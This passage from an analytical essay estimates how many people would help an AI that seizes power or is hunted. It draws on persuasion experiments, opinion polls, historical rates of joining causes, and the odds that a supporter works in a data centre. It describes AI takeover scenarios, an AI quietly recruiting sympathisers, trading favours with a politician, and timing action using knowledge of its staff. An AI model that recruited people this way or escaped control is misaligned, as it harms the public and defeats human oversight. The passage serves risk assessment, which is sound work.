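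But typical AIs and typical people don't seize power. If an AI did, its training must have failed, which Davidson considers only a moderate reason to expect worse of it, because the training might have failed to make the AI accept human control while still giving it fairly good values. A person who seized power would probably be much worse than average too, and might be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for an AI. People are also more likely than AIs to make enormous mistakes. Davidson admits that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting things done, so they may be less kind than today's.

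Readers of the version on LessWrong, a discussion forum, raised many objections. The strongest is that an AI takeover is more likely than a human one to end in extinction, which can't be undone. Hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, and even a dictator usually wants something from other people, if only their fear. Dictators also die or change their minds, so people living under one have some hope of recovery. Other readers replied that a ruler with a very powerful AI might become immortal and replace everyone with machines. This is possible, but the ruler would have to want it, whereas an AI might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its goals. The objection therefore seems stronger than the reply, but how much stronger depends on how hard it is to give an AI good values, which the commenters disagreed about.

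Even if Davidson is wrong, people who find the argument convincing could help an AI for reasons they consider humane. One commenter, who has long worried about the risks of AI, admitted muttering "Claude for President" when frustrated with the government. The commenter imagined an AI guardian with a fixed term of office, which is a wish for AI government (level 2) and far short of helping an AI take power by force. Distrust of the people in charge is common. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 39% of Americans trust neither main party to handle AI well. But about eight in ten want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, so few of them seem to see the AI itself as the answer.

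A tyranny also makes it harder to say what "against humans" means. Suppose a junta plans to rule a country forever with AI-run police, and a different AI offers to overthrow the junta and rule in its place. Compared with a democracy, the second AI would deprive people of a say in their future, but it would take away nothing that they still have under the junta. The most sensible comparison is with whatever would probably happen otherwise. By that standard, someone who helps the AI is siding against humans if they know it would treat people even worse than the junta, but not if they help because they expect people to be better off.

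Tyranny could therefore increase the number of people helping an AI while reducing the share of them who are committed supporters. An estimate of the AI's total help should include both committed supporters and other helpers. It may also be hard to tell a human takeover from an AI one, because any group that seized power this way would depend heavily on AI. An AI could also help an ambitious politician in return for more freedom, and the politician's followers might never learn that they were serving the AI.

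### How far a conversation changes opinions

An AI might also gain supporters by persuading people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models that tried to change their mind about a political issue. The most advanced models changed people's agreement with a statement by an average of about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

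Conversation can also change beliefs about facts. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite nine trials in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A shift of that size would make someone in the middle of the population more sceptical than about two thirds of it.

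In such experiments, researchers pay people to discuss the topic. Velez and colleagues instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the ordinary version and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

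| Treatment | Shift in attitude | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The hidden version had so little effect partly because the subject never came up for 40% of its users, even after the researchers added features to encourage it. Users who did see the arguments still changed their opinions much less than people who had the open conversation. Users of the hidden version were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. In a side test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Participants' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60% of that change remained three weeks later.

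These results suggest that an AI couldn't quietly win over a whole population through everyday chats. It would do better with people who already have long conversations with it, such as users of companion apps. Basic income is also an easy subject for persuasion, because many Americans have no firm opinion on it and give up nothing by changing their minds. An AI that asked people to put their own families in danger would presumably meet far more resistance.

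Nearly all this research measures opinions, and none of it measures action that requires much sacrifice or risk. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In it, AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The effect was smaller for harder tasks. When participants could raise money for the cause by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, those the AI had tried to persuade clicked only about two more times than the others. The researchers describe all these acts as asking relatively little of participants, who risked nothing worse than unwanted email.

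The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, while action increased mainly among people who already did. An AI might therefore gain more by asking its existing sympathisers for help than by trying to win new ones. That could raise the conversion rate for lawful help above the rates for past causes. But a 20-point rise in petition signatures is very weak evidence of how many people would risk prison.

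### Cooler averages and devoted minorities

Public opinion has changed even without an AI trying to change it. According to the Sentience Institute, Americans' moral concern for AI and their tendency to see it as having a mind both rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. By 2023, 10% thought ChatGPT was sentient. But people also came to see AI as more of a threat and became more supportive of bans, so the change was not simply growing sympathy.

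More recent polls show Americans turning against AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that 39% think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. That only returns the figure to about its 2023 level of 40%. The rise was larger among adults under 30, from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Young voters had seemed very willing to hand power to AI in the Rasmussen poll of late 2025, so a repeat of that poll might well give lower figures.

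Most Americans also want AI development to slow down. In September 2026, AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% and 2% in February, and YouGov (2026) found that only 1% said "too slowly" around the start of June. The differences may come from the answer options, since 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure". The share who want faster progress isn't an estimate of an AI's supporters, because someone with an incurable disease might want AI to advance faster and still want people to control it.

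Average warmth towards AI can fall while the number of extreme enthusiasts rises. Suppose that warmth follows a bell curve, and that only people more than three standard deviations above the average, about 0.13% of the population, are devoted to AI. If the average drops by 0.2 standard deviations and nothing else changes, the share above the old threshold falls by half, to 0.07%. But if the standard deviation also grows by 20%, the share rises to 0.38%, almost three times the original.

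Opinions could spread out like this because people are using AI in very different ways. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November. If a fixed share of daily users become deeply attached, the number of attached people would have grown by half in seven months, whatever everyone else thought. The true growth was probably smaller, because people who adopt a technology later tend to be less keen on it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that one in ten adults use chatbots for emotional support. These are the people most likely to become attached. Public hostility could also make devoted users more determined by giving them something to defend an AI against, as OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o did.

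None of these polls can show whether the devoted minority is growing, because it is too small for them to detect. OpenAI could help by repeating its count of heightened attachment with the same method. If the share stayed at 0.15% while the number of users doubled, the number of attached people would double too.

### Forecasts of belief in AI minds

The number of people who could side with an AI out of sympathy may grow a lot over time. Caviola and Saad asked their experts what share of adult citizens would believe that digital minds exist ten years after the first one is created. The median answer was 60%. In 2024 surveys, 11% to 17% of Americans said that sentient AI already existed. If 60% is right, the maximum number of sympathetic supporters would be 3.5 to 5.5 times what it is now.

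For this forecast, the experts had to assume that the first digital mind would arrive by 2040. Without that assumption, their median estimates gave a 20% chance of arrival by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Belief could still spread without any real digital minds, since people judge by how a system behaves. The experts expected human-like behaviour, emotional attachment and media hype to increase belief. They also thought that many people would resist the idea on religious grounds, or because granting rights to machines they use every day would be inconvenient. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously, so 60% may be too high.

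The number of committed supporters would probably grow less than the number of believers. Someone who decides today that a chatbot is conscious disagrees with most people and may feel strongly about it. If most people believed this in 2045, it would be an ordinary opinion that few acted on, much as most people believe that pigs can suffer and still eat pork. Caviola and Saad's experts likewise expected support for full civil rights for digital minds to remain limited.

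### A multiplier from 0.1 to 10

The multiplier has to combine five things: whether the AI seems to be a victim, whether it seems likely to win, how obvious the harm is, how bad the human side is, and the date. Suppose each one either doubles or halves the number of supporters, independently of the others. Their product is then 32, 8, 2, 1/2, 1/8 or 1/32. It falls outside the range from 0.1 to 10 only if all five double the number or all five halve it, which happens in 2 of the 32 possible combinations, or 6%. So 0.1 to 10 is a reasonable range, with 1 as the middle value.

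In the examples below, a factor of 1 means that a feature is about the same as in the middling case.

| Scenario | Victim | Winning | Harm | Human side | Date | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that has killed many people is losing to an ordinary government today | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | about 0.1 |
| A hunted AI pleads for its life before it has hurt anyone | 2 | ½ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
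| An AI in the 2040s is close to overthrowing a brutal junta | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

In the last example, the multiplier applies to everyone who knows what the AI is and helps it anyway. The number of committed supporters would be smaller, because some helpers would reasonably think they were saving people from something worse.

The range rests on judgement, because nobody has measured these factors for an AI. Some could be much larger than two. The exodus from Aum suggests that plain harm might divide support by five or more. If each factor were three instead of two, 12 of the 32 combinations (38%) would fall outside the range. But some features work against each other, which makes the most extreme combinations less likely. For example, an AI can become too powerful to look like a victim.

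A multiplier of 10 is also far too small for an AI that already governs a country, so that case needs its own base rate, taken from wartime Norway. Persuasion isn't one of the five factors, because an AI could talk to people in any of these scenarios. The range for the conversion rate already includes the effect of persuasion, so adding it here would count it twice.

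## Combining the sources into a range

Surveys give an upper limit on how many people would knowingly side with an AI. Multiplying the share of people who hold an opinion by the share of them who act on it gives a lower estimate. The rates at which people joined past causes give another estimate that doesn't depend on polls. For an AI that is at large but doesn't govern anyone, these two estimates are roughly the same. They suggest that about 1,000 to 3,000 US adults would break the law or make a serious personal sacrifice for the AI, though the true number could easily be a few dozen or 50,000.

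The US Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* gives 269.8 million US adults for July 2025, or about 270 million. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* gives a world population of 8.25 billion. If 73% of those people are adults (the US share is 79%), the world has about six billion adults.

### A ceiling from the surveys

About 20% of Americans thought in 2023 that some AI was sentient, and 41% of the young voters polled by Rasmussen Reports would let AI control most public policy. It is tempting to look for an AI's supporters among people who hold both opinions, but separate polls can't show how many people that is. If the two shares are a and b, the overlap lies between

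max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

The overlap between two groups can't be larger than the smaller group. It can be zero unless their shares add up to more than 100%, in which case it must be at least the excess. So shares of 20% and 41% allow any overlap from 0 to 20%. Multiplying them gives about 8%, but that is right only if the two opinions are unrelated.

The lower limit is useful only for common opinions. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers survey of 5,154 US adults in the summer of 2026, found that 72% had used a major AI tool and 59% wanted strict regulation of AI, so at least 31% must have been in both groups. No opinion that resembles siding with an AI is common enough to give a useful lower limit.

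People who hold both opinions are also the wrong group to use for a ceiling, because one motive is enough to make someone help an AI. The share who hold at least one of the two opinions is between 41%, the larger of the two shares, and 61%, their sum, so a safe ceiling has to use the sum.

Both of these inputs are too high. Correcting for careless answers lowers the share who think AI is sentient to between 6% and 13%. The Rutgers survey is a better guide than the Rasmussen poll to how many people want to be ruled by AI, because it covers adults of all ages and asks about particular decisions. Fewer than 10% of its respondents would let an AI decide alone on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Someone who wants an AI to run the country would presumably let it approve a loan, so 10% is a reasonable upper limit. The respondents weren't a random sample. Careless answers have probably inflated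 the figure too, but an inflated figure can still serve as an upper limit.

Adding 13%, 10% and the 0.15% of ChatGPT users who show heightened attachment gives a ceiling of about 23%, or 62 million US adults. This ceiling is low enough to dismiss a claim that half the population would side with an AI, but it counts everyone with a possible motive, so it helps little in estimating how many people actually would.

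### How to multiply uncertain factors

To get an estimate below the ceiling, we can multiply the population by the share of people who would say they'd back the AI, the conversion rate and the scenario multiplier. Each of these could be several times too high or too low, so the calculation has to include their uncertainty.

Suppose we are 90% sure that the opinion share lies between 0.1% and 2%, the conversion rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the multiplier between 0.1 and 10. Suppose also that each factor is *lognormal*, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal quantity is as likely to be more than ten times its median as less than a tenth of it, which suits guesses of this kind.

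The centre of each range is the square root of the product of its lowest and highest values. For the opinion share, this is √(0.001 × 0.02), or 0.45%. The centre is 1 in 1,000 for the conversion rate and 1 for the multiplier. Multiplying the three centres gives about 4.5 people in a million.

For the width, take half the base-10 logarithm of the top divided by the bottom. This *half-width* is 0.65 for the opinion share, whose top is 20 times its bottom, and 1 for each of the others. If the factors are independent, they are unlikely all to be near the top of their ranges at once, so we add the squares of the half-widths and take the square root:

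H = √(0.65² + 1² + 1²) = 1.56

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 36 (10^1.56) in each direction. For 270 million US adults, the estimate is about 1,200 people, with a 90% range from about 30 to 43,000.

### The inputs from the evidence

Those inputs were only illustrative, and the evidence supports slightly different ones. The multiplier is still 0.1 to 10, which comes from combining the scenario's features with the date.

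The closest figure we have for the opinion share is the 3.7% of Global Dialogues participants who would have an AI make community decisions for them. Correcting for careless answers and chance, with an assumed false-positive rate of 2%, left between 0.7% and 3.2%. But the number of careless answers in a survey is hard to estimate. When Mercer tried two screening methods on the same opt-in sample, trap questions flagged 18% of respondents and an automated service flagged 48%. The service may well have flagged many honest people, but the two methods disagree so much that we can't rule out that hardly anyone sincerely chose AI.

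A range of 0.03% to 3% seems fair for the share of people who would say they'd back the AI. The upper end is close to the highest corrected figure. The lower end assumes that ChatGPT's users are typical of all adults and that one in five of those with heightened attachment would take the AI's side. This is a judgement, and a lower end of 0.01% would be hard to refute.

In past causes, conversion rates for help that was illegal or required great personal sacrifice ran from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. The lowest rate is based on survey answers that were not corrected for careless responses, while the opinion share used here has already been corrected. If nine in ten of those answers were careless, the same correction raises the lowest rate to about 1 in 5,000.

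The top of the range is probably too high. It is based on a comparison between the number of US Muslims who justified suicide attacks and the number of people seen as security threats, many of whom may never act. McCauley describes this comparison in an article for ProSocial World.

The adjusted range is 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100. Its centre is about 1 in 700, close to the middle value of 1 in 1,000 from past causes. The range for lawful help is still 0.2% to 15%.

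The world needs one more factor, because people elsewhere may be more or less willing to help an AI than Americans are, as the gap between Chinese and American answers in IE University's 2021 survey suggests. Letting the world's rate be anywhere from a third of the US rate to three times as high gives these results:

| Kind of help | Adults | Centre | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal or very costly | US | 1,100 | 26 to 51,000 |
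| Illegal or very costly | World | 25,000 | 490 to 1.3 million |
| Lawful | US | 14,000 | 280 to 700,000 |
| Lawful | World | 310,000 | 5,400 to 18 million |

The US figure of 1,100 is 270 million × 0.3% × 1/707 × 1, and its range spans a factor of about 45 in each direction. The rows for lawful help probably include most of the people who would break the law, so adding lawful and unlawful help together would count those people twice. The world estimate has an extra factor, which widens the range only from a factor of 45 to 52 in each direction because the other uncertainties are much larger.

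### Applying the historical rates

The record of past causes gives numbers of people directly, without an opinion share or a conversion rate. When an estimate does need a conversion rate, the appropriate rate depends on the AI's position.

| Past case | Rate | US adults | World adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who spied mainly from divided loyalties | 1 in 3.2 million | 84 | 1,900 |
| Volunteers for Islamic State (rounded) | 1 in 100,000 | 2,700 | 60,000 |
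| Norwegians who volunteered for German war service | 1 in 280 | 960,000 | 21 million |

Islamic State is the best match for an AI that is at large and hunted by most governments. Its rate implies that 2,700 US adults would side with such an AI, about two and a half times the 1,100 from multiplying the factors. The two estimates are consistent given how wide the range is.

Only the count of volunteers includes people who joined for reasons other than belief, which probably explains some of the gap. Many of these people wouldn't meet the definition of a committed supporter, so 2,700 may be too high even if the historical rate is right.

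The figure of 84 is low because it counts only people who had both the loyalty and the opportunity to spy.

The Norwegian rate gives an estimate almost 20 times the top of the calculated range. If the AI already governs a country, the Norwegian rate should replace the calculated range, because an average of the two would fit neither an AI in power nor one that isn't.

Another rate comes from Moskalenko and McCauley, who counted fewer than 100 US Muslims associated with terrorism from 2016 to 2018, or at most 1 in 21,500 Muslim adults. Applying that rate to all US adults would give 12,500 people, but jihadist groups appealed to Muslims, not to the whole country. If an AI's natural audience is the people who think AI is sentient, at most 13% of adults, the same rate gives about 1,600.

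The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the top of the conversion range, the Islamic State rate and the figure of 1,600 all come from data on jihadists. If AI appeals to people in a way that no political or religious cause ever has, all of these estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

### Which input matters most

In the illustrative calculation, the conversion rate and the scenario each contributed 41% of the sum of the squared half-widths, and the opinion share contributed 17%. With the inputs from the evidence, the opinion share and the scenario each contribute 37%, and the conversion rate contributes 27%. The table shows how much the US range for illegal help would narrow if we knew some of these inputs exactly and its centre stayed the same.

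| Known exactly | Factor either way | US range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 26 to 51,000 |
| Conversion rate | 26 | 44 to 30,000 |
| Opinion share | 21 | 56 to 23,000 |
| Scenario multiplier | 21 | 56 to 23,000 |
| Opinion share and scenario multiplier | 7 | 160 to 8,100 |

Even a perfect survey would leave the answer uncertain by a factor of 21 in each direction, but it would still be worth doing because nobody has measured the opinion share. An easier way to narrow the range somewhat is to make the estimate for one particular AI, such as a hunted one that has already killed people, so that it doesn't have to cover all the others. This wouldn't reduce the factor all the way to 21, because some doubt would remain about how people would react to that AI.

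### When the factors rise together

The calculation assumed that the factors were independent, but they may not be. In a situation that already favoured it, an unusually charming AI might win over more people and also make each of them more willing to act. If all the factors always rise and fall together, their errors no longer partly cancel, and we have to add the half-widths directly. In the illustrative calculation, the sum is 0.65 + 1 + 1 = 2.65, so the uncertainty factor grows from about 36 to about 450. With the inputs from the evidence, it grows from 45 to about 700, and the US range becomes 2 to 810,000. At the top of that range, 3% of adults would back the AI, 1 in 100 of them would act, and the scenario would multiply the result by ten.

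Factors can also move in opposite directions. As an opinion spreads, it usually picks up many people who hold it weakly, which lowers the conversion rate. If the opinion share and the conversion rate were perfectly opposed, the factor would shrink from 45 to about 10.

Research on political violence gives some support to each possibility. In UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026), 52.2% of Republicans who support Donald Trump's Make America Great Again movement thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one political aim, compared with 32.1% of strong Democrats. But almost the same share of each group, 1.5% and 1.4%, was very or completely willing to kill someone. Among people who thought violence was justified, a smaller share of the Republicans than of the Democrats seems to have been ready to act on that view.

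The results for acting alone show the opposite pattern. Of the Republicans, 6.3% were willing to commit political violence alone, compared with 2.8% of the Democrats, a larger proportional difference than in opinion. Changes over time fit the first pattern better. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of all adults who justified violence rose from 32.3% to 35.6%, while willingness to kill fell slightly.

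This evidence doesn't justify assuming either extreme, so independence is a reasonable compromise. A cautious planner should still consider the most dangerous cases, in which all the factors rise together.

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to treat a belief as a commitment. If 17% of Americans think AI is sentient, it is wrong to count those 46 million people as supporters. The error is easy to spot when the result is in the tens of millions, but it can be harder to spot in a longer calculation. Multiplying the 46 million by 1 in 1,000 gives 46,000, which looks sensible. But that conversion rate is for people who say they would back the AI in a conflict, and hardly any of the 46 million have said so.

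Discounting twice for careless answers makes the estimate too low. Suppose a poll finds that 2% of people would back an AI, but nine in ten of those supporters answered carelessly, so the true share is 0.2%. In a similar poll about an older cause, 1 in 50,000 of the people who voiced support went on to act, which means 1 in 5,000 of the sincere ones. Multiplying 2% by 1 in 50,000 gives about 108 US adults, as does multiplying 0.2% by 1 in 5,000. Multiplying 0.2% by 1 in 50,000 applies the discount twice and gives 11. Leaving the bottom of the conversion range at 1 in 50,000 would have caused a milder error of the same kind, lowering the central estimate from 1,100 to 360.

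The scenario multiplier can cause the same error. The 1,000 to 2,000 people who stayed in Aum Shinrikyo already knew about the subway attack, so a rate based on them already reflects the effect of obvious crimes. Reducing that rate because the AI's crimes are obvious would count the effect twice.

Applying US rates to the world scales the total by population and ignores differences between countries. Using the whole population of 8.25 billion makes the estimate worse, because that figure includes more than two billion children. Even the US estimate combines an opinion figure of 3.7% from people in 69 countries with conversion rates that came mostly from the United States.

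The last mistake is to quote a single number without the range, since neither the central estimate nor the average is much use by itself. The central estimate is about 1,100 Americans, but on these assumptions there is less than a one in four chance that the true number is within a factor of two of that. The average over all the possibilities is about 16,000, because a small chance of a very large number raises it.

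Estimating the number of civilisations in our galaxy poses a similar problem, because it also means multiplying a string of uncertain factors. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) gives a toy example in which each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying single best guesses makes an empty galaxy look almost impossible, but drawing each factor at random from its range makes an empty galaxy quite plausible on the same evidence.

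### Headcount and access

Most of the 1,100 people would be of little use to an AI that needed someone inside a data centre. If 10,000 people in the US have jobs with sensitive access to powerful AI systems, they make up 1 in 27,000 adults. If these workers are typical, the expected number of supporters among them is 1,100/27,000, or about 0.04, so the chance of at least one is about 4%.

That 4% uses only the centre of the range. Averaging the chance over the whole range raises it to about 16%, because in part of the range supporters are common enough that a workforce of 10,000 would almost certainly contain one. The record of espionage gives similar figures. A rate of 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 50,000 among people with access means 0.02 to 0.2 supporters in the workforce, and a 2% to 18% chance of at least one.

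The workers aren't typical, though, and how they got these jobs could matter more than anything in the calculation. Vetting and a good salary should keep some supporters out. The AI researchers Dreksler and colleagues surveyed were more sceptical than the public that today's AI has experiences. If the workers are like them, knowing how the systems work should also keep some supporters out. If all this made supporters ten times rarer, the chance of at least one would drop from 4% to 0.4%.

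But people who think AI should replace humanity may be especially keen to work on it, and those researchers were much less opposed than the public to building AI that has experiences. If supporters were ten times as common inside the workforce as outside, the chance that it included at least one would be about 35%. Supporters could also deliberately seek out these jobs. If only 1 in 100 of the 1,100 were hired, the workforce would contain 11, more than 250 times the number expected by chance.

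Turnover also raises the number. If a tenth of the workers leave each year and are replaced, about 20,000 people will have held these jobs after ten years, which doubles the expected number of supporters who have had access at some point. An AI that needs help in a particular week can use only the supporters working there then, but one that is willing to wait could choose when to act, and it might learn a good deal about the staff from working with them every day.
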